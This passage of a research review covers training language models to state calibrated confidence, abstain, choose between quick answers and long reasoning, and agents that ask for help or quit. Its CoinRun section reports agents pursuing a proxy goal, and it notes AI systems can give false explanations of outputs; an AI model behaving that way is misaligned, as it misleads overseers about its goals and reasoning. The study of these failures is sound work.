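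A confidence stated before reasoning estimates how often the model would solve the problem, whereas one stated afterwards estimates whether the answer it has just written is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give both. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, CALIBER trains the confidence before reasoning towards 0.75 in all eight, and the confidence afterwards towards 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. Training both towards 0.75 would teach the model to ignore signs that a particular attempt had gone wrong.

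Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with methods that ask for only one confidence estimate, using the same training procedure for all. On BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER had 52.5% lower calibration error than with the best alternative, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. CALIBER also had the lowest calibration error and Brier score on two datasets outside the training environment, GPQA (graduate-level science) and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was competitive but not the best. These comparisons do not show that the model's confidence is accurate enough to act on in a new environment.

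In another experiment, training improved a model's calibration but not how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Most of their confidence values were a few high numbers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model mainly shifted between a few common values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

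Reinforcement learning can reward only the reports that a model makes. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99 of 100 attempts and 0.3 in the other, training can rarely reward 0.3, even if it is the better report. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards a given report is at most proportional to how often the model already makes it. The same difficulty kept the maze network on its safe path.

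To fix this, they show the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. They then balance the examples so that every target appears equally often. Across 16 question sets and five training methods, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination, while accuracy stayed similar.

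### Self-knowledge or general caution

A model could earn much of these rewards by becoming more cautious about every answer. After ordinary training, Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, where it was wrong 37% of the time, and 0.46 on the other collections, where it was wrong 46% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would produce exactly these figures, and lowering its confidence equally on all of them would reduce the calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

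Stating the same moderate confidence on every question could produce most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the score from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored $0.62\times0.38$, or about 0.24, so a constant would have achieved roughly 85% of the improvement. On the other collections, RLCR reduced the score from 0.46 to 0.21, and always stating 62% would have given about 0.25 because average accuracy was similar. General caution can therefore appear to transfer to a new environment.

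The AUROC is a better test because a constant confidence always scores 0.5. RLCR averaged 0.68 on unfamiliar collections, which is good evidence that the model learned something about which answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues' model failed the same kind of test during training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The two experiments used the same reward but different starting models and questions, so the reward alone does not determine whether a model learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

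The corresponding control for abstention is to abstain at random equally often. On MATH, abstaining at random on 34% of the problems would have reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to about 7.5%, while Reinforced Hesitation reduced them to 2.75%. On AIME, abstaining at random until errors fell to 8.9% would have reduced the ordinarily trained model's success rate to at most 2.4%, while the success rate of Arora and colleagues' model fell by only 3.1 points. Both trained models therefore abstained more often on problems they would have got wrong.

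They might still have learned only which problems look hard. A rule based on the complexity of the statements would explain why the model abstained on nearly all the hard logic puzzles. Such a rule would work for any model of similar ability, but it could fail on easy puzzles with complex statements or on simple-looking puzzles that contain a trap. Kadavath and colleagues' test would help, because it checks whether a model predicts its own successes better than it predicts another model's. A model that had learned only a general sense of difficulty should predict both equally well.

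Comparing several attempts at the same question holds its difficulty constant. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 each puzzle repeatedly until it answered, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% of puzzles, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so about four fifths of the extra answers were right. The model could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had first abstained on, which suggests that its abstentions partly reflected how a particular attempt had gone. CALIBER's second confidence is meant to capture how an attempt has gone, and its AUROC among attempts at a single question would measure how well it does so.

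Reward training should also have to outperform simpler ways of improving calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) adjusts an existing confidence score by having the model answer each question twice and recording whether the answers agree. This method requires no correct answers and no retraining of the language model, and it substantially reduced calibration error across nine reasoning models and five tasks. Agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. But if questions from the new environment are available, a method like this could correct the overall level of confidence, so reward training is worth the extra compute only if it better distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

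Tests in new environments also need to count the correct answers lost when a model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with Reinforced Hesitation on one set of medical exam questions, MedMCQA, and found the same tradeoff between errors and coverage when they tested it on another, MedQA. That is encouraging, because probes had transferred poorly between these two exams, though those probes were trained on MedQA and tested on MedMCQA. But the subject and the multiple-choice format stayed the same, so a rule about which medical questions look hard might also transfer.

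A more decisive experiment would change the model's ability and keep the questions the same. Researchers could teach a model to solve one type of puzzle on which it used to abstain, without rewarding it for confidence or abstention. If the model had learned to recognise its own weaknesses, it should start answering that type and keep abstaining on the others. If it had instead learned to abstain on puzzles that look a certain way, it would keep abstaining on all of them.

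## Training models to choose between a quick answer and longer reasoning

A model that has low confidence in its first answer can spend more computation on the question instead of abstaining. Many recent language models can either answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first. To choose well, a model needs a signal of when its quick answer is likely to be correct. Experimenters can check the choice by running the model both ways on the same question.

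### When longer reasoning is worth its cost

Rational metareasoning, a theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, treats each step of thinking as an action that is worth taking if its expected benefit to the final decision outweighs the time and computation it uses. Reasoning that could not change the answer has no benefit, even when the question is hard. *Learning to select computations* (2017) formally states the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation has positive value.

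Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, the quick answer is right with probability $p_q$, and the answer after reasoning is right with probability $p_r$. If reasoning takes $n$ extra tokens at a cost of $\lambda$ each, it is worthwhile when

$$p_r-p_q>\lambda n.$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and every 1,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.05. On an easy question, the quick answer might be right 96% of the time, and reasoning for 600 extra tokens might raise that to 98%. The expected gain of 0.02 is less than the penalty of 0.03, so the model should answer at once. On a hard question, 8,000 extra tokens might raise the chance of being right from 20% to 75%. The gain of 0.55 exceeds the penalty of 0.40, so the model should reason. On an even harder question, the same 8,000 tokens might raise the chance only from 1% to 3%, so the model should answer at once.

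The model therefore needs accurate estimates of how reliable its quick answer is and how much reasoning would help. CALIBER's first confidence, which a model outputs before reasoning, estimates only $p_r$. If a model wrongly estimates that its quick answer to the hard question is 96% likely to be right, its expected gain from reasoning is at most 0.04, so it answers at once and is usually wrong. If reasoning always led to the right answer, the condition for reasoning would become $1-p_q>\lambda n$, which is Chow's rule with $\lambda n$ in place of the penalty for abstaining.

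### How people may learn which heuristic fits

People also choose between simple and elaborate strategies. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of choosing between two films. Film A has the higher rating, while film B has a well-known director and an Oscar. Someone who uses only the best single cue, the rating, picks A, while someone who counts all three cues equally picks B because it is better on two of them.

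Either rule can be right, depending on the weights. If the rating deserves a weight of 4, the director 2 and the Oscar 1, A wins by 4 to 3. No combination of lesser cues can outweigh the rating, so the one-cue rule always agrees with the full calculation. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, B wins by 4 to 3, and counting the cues equally gives the same result with less effort.

Binz and colleagues propose that people learn such rules from earlier problems in the same environment, while limiting how much computation they use. They built a model that learns this way and simulated it in three kinds of environment. When the model was given the cues' order of importance but not their weights, it learned to rely on the most important cue. When it was given only the information that every cue counted in an option's favour, it learned to weight the cues equally. When it was given neither, it learned a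 separate weight for each cue. In three experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic where it was the best strategy for someone with limited computation.

Earlier studies had found mixed evidence that people use heuristics, and Binz and colleagues suggest that this is because the best strategy depends on the environment. In one of those studies, by Rieskamp and Otto, people began by weighing all the cues and only slowly adopted the one-cue rule in an environment that favoured it. Choosing a heuristic well may therefore take practice, as Kahneman and Klein argued for intuition. People may also keep using an old heuristic for a while after the environment stops favouring it.

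### Rewarding only useful reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to train language models on the value of reasoning. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, they reward a chain of reasoning $z$ by

$$\log \pi(y\mid z,x)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer and $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain. Suppose each token costs 0.005. A 100-token chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 earns $1.39-0.5=0.89$. If the same chain only raises it from 0.90 to 0.95, it earns $0.05-0.5=-0.45$.

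De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four reasoning chains for each question. They kept the chains that scored above that question's average, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. They trained on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic questions, and compared the result with STaR, which keeps any chain that leads to a right answer. A 3-billion-parameter model used 23% fewer tokens than with STaR and scored 50.1% instead of 47.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model used 32% fewer and scored 63.5% instead of 61.9%.

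A model could save tokens by reasoning less about every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions each model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. With the new reward, the smaller model's chains were 50% shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods. The new reward shortened its chains by about 31% on both easy and hard questions, without making the model more selective.

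They also tested both models on MMLU-CF, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects that the training did not include. The smaller model scored slightly higher than with STaR, while the larger one scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2% with STaR. Both used far fewer tokens. The margins of error overlap, but the larger model's result suggests that a model trained to be brief may also give short answers where brevity reduces accuracy. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) observes that the method optimises existing reasoning without adding a component for a model to monitor itself.

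### Thinkless and AdaptThink

Later methods turn the choice into a single step at the start of the response. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, first trained a small reasoning model to imitate a long-winded model after one marker and a concise model after another. Reinforcement learning then taught it which marker to write. A right answer earns 1 if it is short and $1-\gamma$ if it is long, and any wrong answer earns $-1$. The expected rewards are $2p_q-1$ for a quick answer and $(2-\gamma)p_r-1$ for a long one, so the model should reason when

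$$p_q<\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)p_r.$$

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a fixed bonus $\delta$ for skipping the reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. Training then favours the quick answer only if $p_q+\delta$ is greater than both $p_r$ and the original model's accuracy on that question. The paper sets $\delta$ to 0.05, so the model should give up at most 5 percentage points of accuracy to avoid reasoning.

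The two rules differ on questions the model rarely answers correctly, even with reasoning. If reasoning raises accuracy from 4% to 8%, AdaptThink favours the quick answer because the gain is below 5 points. With $\gamma=0.5$, Thinkless favours reasoning because 4% is less than three quarters of 8%.

Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the model's results before and after training. The starting figures differ partly because Zhang and colleagues capped the length of responses at about 16,000 tokens. The three mathematics tests, from easiest to hardest, are GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and AIME. MMLU, the only test outside mathematics, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

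| Method and test | Answered without reasoning | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkless, GSM8K | 87% | 1,919 → 624 | 83.5% → 84.2% |
| Thinkless, MATH-500 | 48% | 5,675 → 2,555 | 86.1% → 81.8% |
| Thinkless, AIME | 0% | 18,063 → 7,099 | 28.0% → 27.3% |
| AdaptThink, GSM8K | 87% | 978 → 480 | 79.0% → 83.1% |
| AdaptThink, MATH-500 | 77% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 80.6% → 82.0% |
| AdaptThink, AIME | 40% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 29.4% → 31.0% |
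| AdaptThink, MMLU | 16% | 1,724 → 1,055 | 35.7% → 42.2% |

Both models reasoned more often on the harder mathematics, but choosing when to reason accounts for only part of the tokens saved. On AIME, the Thinkless model reasoned about every problem and used 61% fewer tokens, all because its reasoning was shorter. On MMLU, AdaptThink skipped reasoning on 16% of questions. If its reasoning on those questions would have been of typical length, skipping it accounts for about 250 of the 669 tokens saved per question, averaged over all questions.

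The accuracy gains are also hard to attribute to selection. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdaptThink answered 99.6% of GSM8K questions without reasoning and got 91.0% right overall, whereas the original model got 85.1% right without reasoning. The trained model used reasoning so rarely on these questions that training must have improved the quick answers themselves. A fair test of selection would assign the trained model's two modes at random, using reasoning as often as the model had chosen it. If the model had been choosing well, its accuracy should then fall.

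Fang and colleagues included a random control, but it switched between two separate models, a reasoning model and a standard one, rather than between the trained model's modes. On MATH-500, this control sent about 48% of questions to the reasoning model and reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for Thinkless. A separate language model that judged each question's difficulty reached 79.5% while sending only a quarter of the questions for reasoning. On GSM8K, it scored 85.9%, above Thinkless's 84.2%. A general sense of which questions look hard can therefore explain much of the benefit on easier mathematics. On AIME, however, this judge sent fewer than half the problems for reasoning, and accuracy was only 16.7%.

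AdaptThink's bonus for quick answers also doesn't depend on how many tokens they save. Before training, reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 29.3 on AIME. A bonus of 5 points therefore favours quick answers on GSM8K and reasoning on AIME, and the trained model learned this pattern. But reasoning took about 400 extra tokens on GSM8K and 8,400 on AIME. If the value rule deducts 5 points per 1,000 tokens, the deduction for reasoning is 2 points on GSM8K and 42 on AIME, so the rule favours reasoning on GSM8K and quick answers on AIME. These are averages, and individual questions may differ, but a model that reasons longer on harder questions does not necessarily use its tokens well.

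### Why models settle on one mode

These methods need safeguards to keep both modes in use. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes *routing collapse*, in which the mode with a slightly higher reward appears more often in training, so training reinforces it more, until the other disappears. AdaptThink prevents this by forcing half of the training attempts into each mode. The original reasoning model almost never skips its reasoning, so without forced attempts it would have almost no quick answers to learn from.

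In Thinkless, the usual training method made the model collapse into short answers within 120 training steps. That method averages the learning signal over every token in a response, so the marker that selects the mode gets a tiny share of the signal in a long response and a larger share in a short one. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the marker its own weight, independent of response length.

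Models can also drift towards reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards tend to reinforce responses that resemble the thinking mode. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones each pushed the model towards such responses. In tests on calls to software tools, a task outside mathematics, *Ada-RS* (2026) found that simple training on preferred responses left a model reasoning every time. Filtering the training responses with a reward for efficiency made it reason far less often while maintaining accuracy.

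### Training only the choice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, apply reinforcement learning only to the token that selects the mode, either a quick answer or longer reasoning. They first fine-tune a reasoning model on its own correct answers, some with reasoning and some without, so that it can produce both. In the second stage, called RPO, the model attempts each question equally often in both modes, and they count the correct answers in each.

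Each count's score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the same mode across the batch. Suppose quick attempts succeed 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and long attempts 80%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The table shows the scores for three questions. If the model starts out equally likely to choose either mode, training moves it towards the one with the higher score.

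| Question | Quick score | Long score | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes always right | +1.25 | +0.67 | Quick |
| Only the long mode right | −1.25 | +0.67 | Long |
| Both modes always wrong | −1.25 | −2.67 | Quick |

These choices are sensible, including the choice to answer quickly when reasoning would not help. But the scores depend on the other questions in the batch, so the method does not apply a fixed penalty for reasoning. Kim and colleagues also multiply the quick count by a small bonus. In their formulas as written, this has almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation of the quick counts cancels it.

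RPO takes about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods. Even before RPO, the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to the quick mode was a usable signal of when a quick answer would be right. On MATH-500, Kim and colleagues set a threshold that sent 62 of the 500 questions to the quick mode, which got 93.6% of them right. Overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when the model reasoned every time. A lower threshold sent 155 questions to the quick mode but reduced overall accuracy to 82.2%, so the signal could replace reasoning on only about an eighth of the questions without lowering accuracy.

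Kim and colleagues report that models trained on mathematics also adapted their reasoning to science and programming questions. That would be stronger evidence of transfer than Thinkless provides, since Fang and colleagues tested only on mathematics. But as with abstention, the models may have learned only which questions look hard.

Comparing accuracy between the modes does not show whether a model chooses well between them. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model to skip reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions, and its quick answers were right more often than its reasoned ones. Any model that answers easy questions quickly and reasons about hard ones will show this pattern, even if it sometimes chooses the wrong mode.

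### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three, and the farmer must not leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold everything at once, one crossing is enough, but a model trained on many copies of the original puzzle may still give the seven-crossing solution.

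This is a hard case for a model deciding whether to reason, because the question's familiarity makes it look easy. Suppose the quick answer is right for 99% of the training questions that resemble this one. The expected gain from reasoning is then at most 0.01, which is less than the penalty for even 300 tokens at the rate used above. But on the changed puzzle, the quick answer is wrong and the gain could be close to 1. Familiarity also misleads a language model when it recognises a name but does not know the fact in question.

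The altered puzzle contains evidence that the familiar answer is wrong, unlike the kitchen, where only the owner's wishes have changed. But the model has to read the conditions carefully to find that evidence, which it tends not to do in quick mode. The rewards in Thinkless and AdaptThink would not correct this unless the training questions included altered puzzles. Adding some might help, though when McCoy and colleagues added examples to remove one of BERT's shortcuts, BERT learned a new one.

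Experiments from 2025 found this kind of error even in models that reason before answering. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues changed a phrase in elementary-school problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. They reported performance losses of about 60% for leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues altered difficult competition problems so that the original method stopped working. The accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered problems were harder, but this is a less plausible explanation for the losses on the elementary problems.

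Choosing to reason would therefore not have been enough, because these models could reason at length and still follow the familiar solution. In the value rule, $p_r$ was also lower than it appeared. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones reason much better, so these results do not show whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail in this way.

Testing current models requires newly altered puzzles, because published ones may have entered the training data. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, raise a similar concern about tasks from psychology experiments, and recommend replacing them with problems that have the same structure but different content. These replacements would test whether a model can recognise a familiar problem when its content has changed. Altered puzzles test whether it notices that a familiar-looking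 problem is actually new, and a model could pass either test while failing the other.

### Training selection separately from execution

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems have many strategies for solving problems but are poor at managing those strategies. They describe a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Her ability to recognise when to rely on someone else's knowledge is a separate skill from her medical knowledge. They suggest that a system needs to obtain the right information, choose between strategies that give conflicting advice, and check the outcome for signs that the chosen strategy has failed.

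One proposal is to train these skills in two steps. A model would first learn to select a strategy, for example by recognising when to admit ignorance, and then learn to carry it out. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) offers a related theory of human learning, in which people first follow explicit instructions for monitoring their own thinking, and the monitoring gradually becomes automatic with practice. This makes the proposal plausible, but it does not show that the same order would work for language models.

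Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that training usually scores a model's outputs rather than the reasoning behind them, and that a judge can approve an output for the wrong reasons. They suggest also training models on whether their explanations for choosing a strategy are acceptable, but note that AI systems can give false explanations of their outputs.

The experiments on reasoning modes give the proposal some support. Thinkless became stable once the choice of mode had its own learning signal, and Kim and colleagues could train the choice alone. In these experiments, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer before it learned to choose between them, whereas Johnson and colleagues suggest the reverse order. Learning to produce both first is practical because nobody can measure which mode works better on a question until the model can use both.

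Other results suggest that selection and execution should not be kept entirely separate. When Fang and colleagues gave the choice of mode much more weight, the model settled its choices sooner. They warn that the model can then assign questions to long reasoning before its quick answers have improved. Similarly, a selector that is trained once and not updated could become outdated when the model's abilities change.

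These experiments also don't remove the difficulty of scoring only outputs, because RPO rewards a choice according to how often each mode gives the right answer, whatever the model based the choice on. RPO also requires questions with checkable answers, because it has to mark many attempts in each mode. Johnson and colleagues are mainly concerned with problems that lack such answers, for example because they involve conflicting values or outcomes that nobody can list in advance. A person would have to judge which strategy was right for those problems, and the model would learn that person's judgement, including any mistakes.

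## Experiments with agents that ask for help or stop

An agent takes many actions in a row, so even a small error rate can spoil most of its attempts. If each action is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the agent completes 100 actions without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. Each action also affects what the agent faces next, so one mistake can lead to situations unlike any in its training. The agent can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

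*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a *proxy goal*, something that correlated with reward in training, instead of the intended goal. Other agents lose their skills in the new environment and get stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider the skilled agent potentially more dangerous, because it can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would not.

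### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of levels, but always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. According to Plaut, an agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

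Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the right end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agents hit the real coin more often than that, so they did not ignore it completely.

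The agent might have learned to run to the wall or simply to run right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

CoinRun agents also have a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the agent's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic would therefore be a poor reliability signal in CoinRun. Its estimate would rise as the agent left the coin behind and approached the wall, when a low estimate would be needed to warn that the attempt was going badly.

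Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. The failure is therefore easy to prevent if someone realises before training that the coin's position matters.

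In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training could not show whether colour or shape mattered, so even a more skilful agent would have had to ask which object to find.

### Asking a mentor for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor what to do. Asking for help consistently improved its performance. However, when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin. If so, a detector that reads this state lacks the information it needs, like the cow classifier that uses only the ground.

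Czempin, Trinh and colleagues ran a newer version of the experiment in 2026, and Plaut reports its results. At every step, the agent either followed its trained policy or asked for help, and once it asked, the mentor played the rest of the level. They varied how readily the agent asked, so they could plot its average score against how often it asked.

They compared each method with handing random levels to the mentor from the start. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 80% of levels, for an average of 8 points, and the mentor always gets it. Handing over a random 20% of levels raises the average to 8.4. With a perfect signal, the agent would hand over exactly the 20% it was going to fail, and the average would be 10. To be useful, a signal has to give a higher average than random handover at the same rate of asking.

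Two simple methods did best, though with only moderate success. In one, the agent asks for help when the MSP, here the probability of its most likely next action, falls below a threshold. In the other, it asks with the same small probability at every step. Neither an ensemble nor a learned novelty detector, which draws a boundary around the training data and flags anything outside it, did better than random handovers. Plaut suggests that these detectors may fail because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they are usually tested on.

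In the 2024 tests, control returned to the agent after the mentor had helped, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

A fixed chance of asking at each step can beat a random handover at the start because the agent is more likely to ask during long attempts. If the chance is 0.5% per step, the probability that the agent has asked is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. When the coin lies in the agent's path, the level ends quickly, probably before the agent has asked, but when the agent misses the coin, it waits at the wall until it asks, and the mentor can then go back for the coin.

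Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent and it took 50 steps to get there, the agent would have asked for help in only 22% of the levels where it missed the coin. He proposes this change to the game as a harder test. The MSP might also do worse in that test if, like the signals in the 2024 experiment, it falls only after the agent has gone wrong.

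### Handing over control in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. Unlike the CoinRun agent of 2026, these agents could take control back.

The agents paid for each step that the expert controlled. If $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for an action and $\bar R$ the expert's average reward per step, a step under the expert's control scores

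$$R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the price of help. If the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.2. With $\alpha=0.5$, handing over 20 steps costs 2 points. With $\alpha=1$, an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues averaged the results over several prices, since users will differ in how much an expert's time is worth to them.

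Before the agent encounters the expert or the new environment, its developers have to choose a rule for when it asks for help. Danesh and colleagues therefore test candidate rules in the training environment, with the trained agent standing in for the expert and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, standing in for the trained agent. They pick the rule that performs best. The weaker agent should do about as badly in these tests as the real agent will in the new environment, so the developers need a rough idea of how badly that will be.

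No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of a near-optimal rule that Danesh and colleagues trained with the real expert in the test environment. They attribute this gap to the simple form of the rules rather than to the rehearsal. But this kind of rehearsal reproduces a lack of skill and would probably not reproduce a wrong goal, because in CoinRun's training levels the weaker agent and the stand-in expert would both run right and find the coin there.

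### Predicting failure during an attempt

A fixed chance per step worked well in CoinRun, which suggests that the length of an attempt is a strong sign of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested whether a language model could learn a better sign. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). With every action, it stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

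The reward for confidence is the same one Damani and colleagues used, based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, but here the outcome is whether the whole attempt succeeded. Every step in a failed attempt counts as a 0, even if the action was sensible. Hathidara chose this target because a long task can have many valid solutions, so it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

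He first trained the model on recorded attempts. The table gives the AUROC of several scores for separating steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. The third column of figures is for a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the model's output. The last column is for the trained confidence after he removed the part that these two numbers could explain.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length only | Trained confidence, with these removed |
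|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training improved the stated confidence in all three environments, but the formula did better in two of them, even though it uses no information about the task. The trained confidence still contained some information that the formula lacked. The WebShop figures are uncertain because they rest on only about 20 successes.

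Hathidara then trained agents on their own attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward, and compared their confidence with the number of steps taken so far.

| Score | AUROC, all steps | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Confidence after training | 0.74–0.80 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.82–0.85 | 0.50 |

A step count predicts failure so well because failed attempts run longer. Suppose that successful attempts always take 10 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 30. Every step after the tenth then belongs to a failure. These late steps make up two thirds of the steps in failed attempts. The other third fall in the same range as the steps in successful attempts, where the count does no better than chance, so the AUROC is $\frac23+\frac13\times\frac12$, or about 0.83. Over the first three steps, the count can't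 distinguish failures from successes because every attempt includes those steps.

A step count is a good way to stop an agent that is wasting time, but it cannot prevent an early mistake, and the right limit depends on how long tasks normally take. A rule that stops every attempt after 20 steps would fail in an environment where most successful attempts take 30. For decisions near the start, the trained confidence was clearly better than the step count.

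The agent had mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. Even at the first step, before the environment had responded, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones. This comparison covered 7 to 13 tasks, so it could have missed a modest effect. In TextWorld, the agent got better at this during the first few steps, but a control experiment could not establish whether the confidence reward was responsible.

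The practical benefit was mixed. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts after training, up from 49% before. The agent still succeeded on about 20% of its tasks. But if an operator had let it attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on 35% or 36% of them, before or after training.

Calibration improved far more, mostly because the agent became less confident about everything. Its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, which was closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, about 5%. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that always stated the average success rate would have scored in the same range.

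Hathidara also trained an agent on live attempts in WebShop, but it succeeded so rarely (0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after) that the result was inconclusive. He tested each agent on new tasks from the environment it had trained in. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to predict failure in a familiar environment, but they do not test whether it can still do so in a new one.

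### Telling an agent that it may quit

An agent with no mentor to ask can still stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would stop sensibly if simply told they could. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several steps. Another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

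The standard prompt tells the agent to help the user and, at each turn, to give either its next action or a final answer. Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on every task with this prompt and with two longer ones. One adds only that the agent may quit at any time. The other tells the agent it must quit if it cannot rule out negative consequences, needs more information about the task or the situation, or does not know enough to judge the risks. A colleague who did not know the details of the experiment wrote these instructions.

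| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit under stated conditions | +0.40 | −0.03 |

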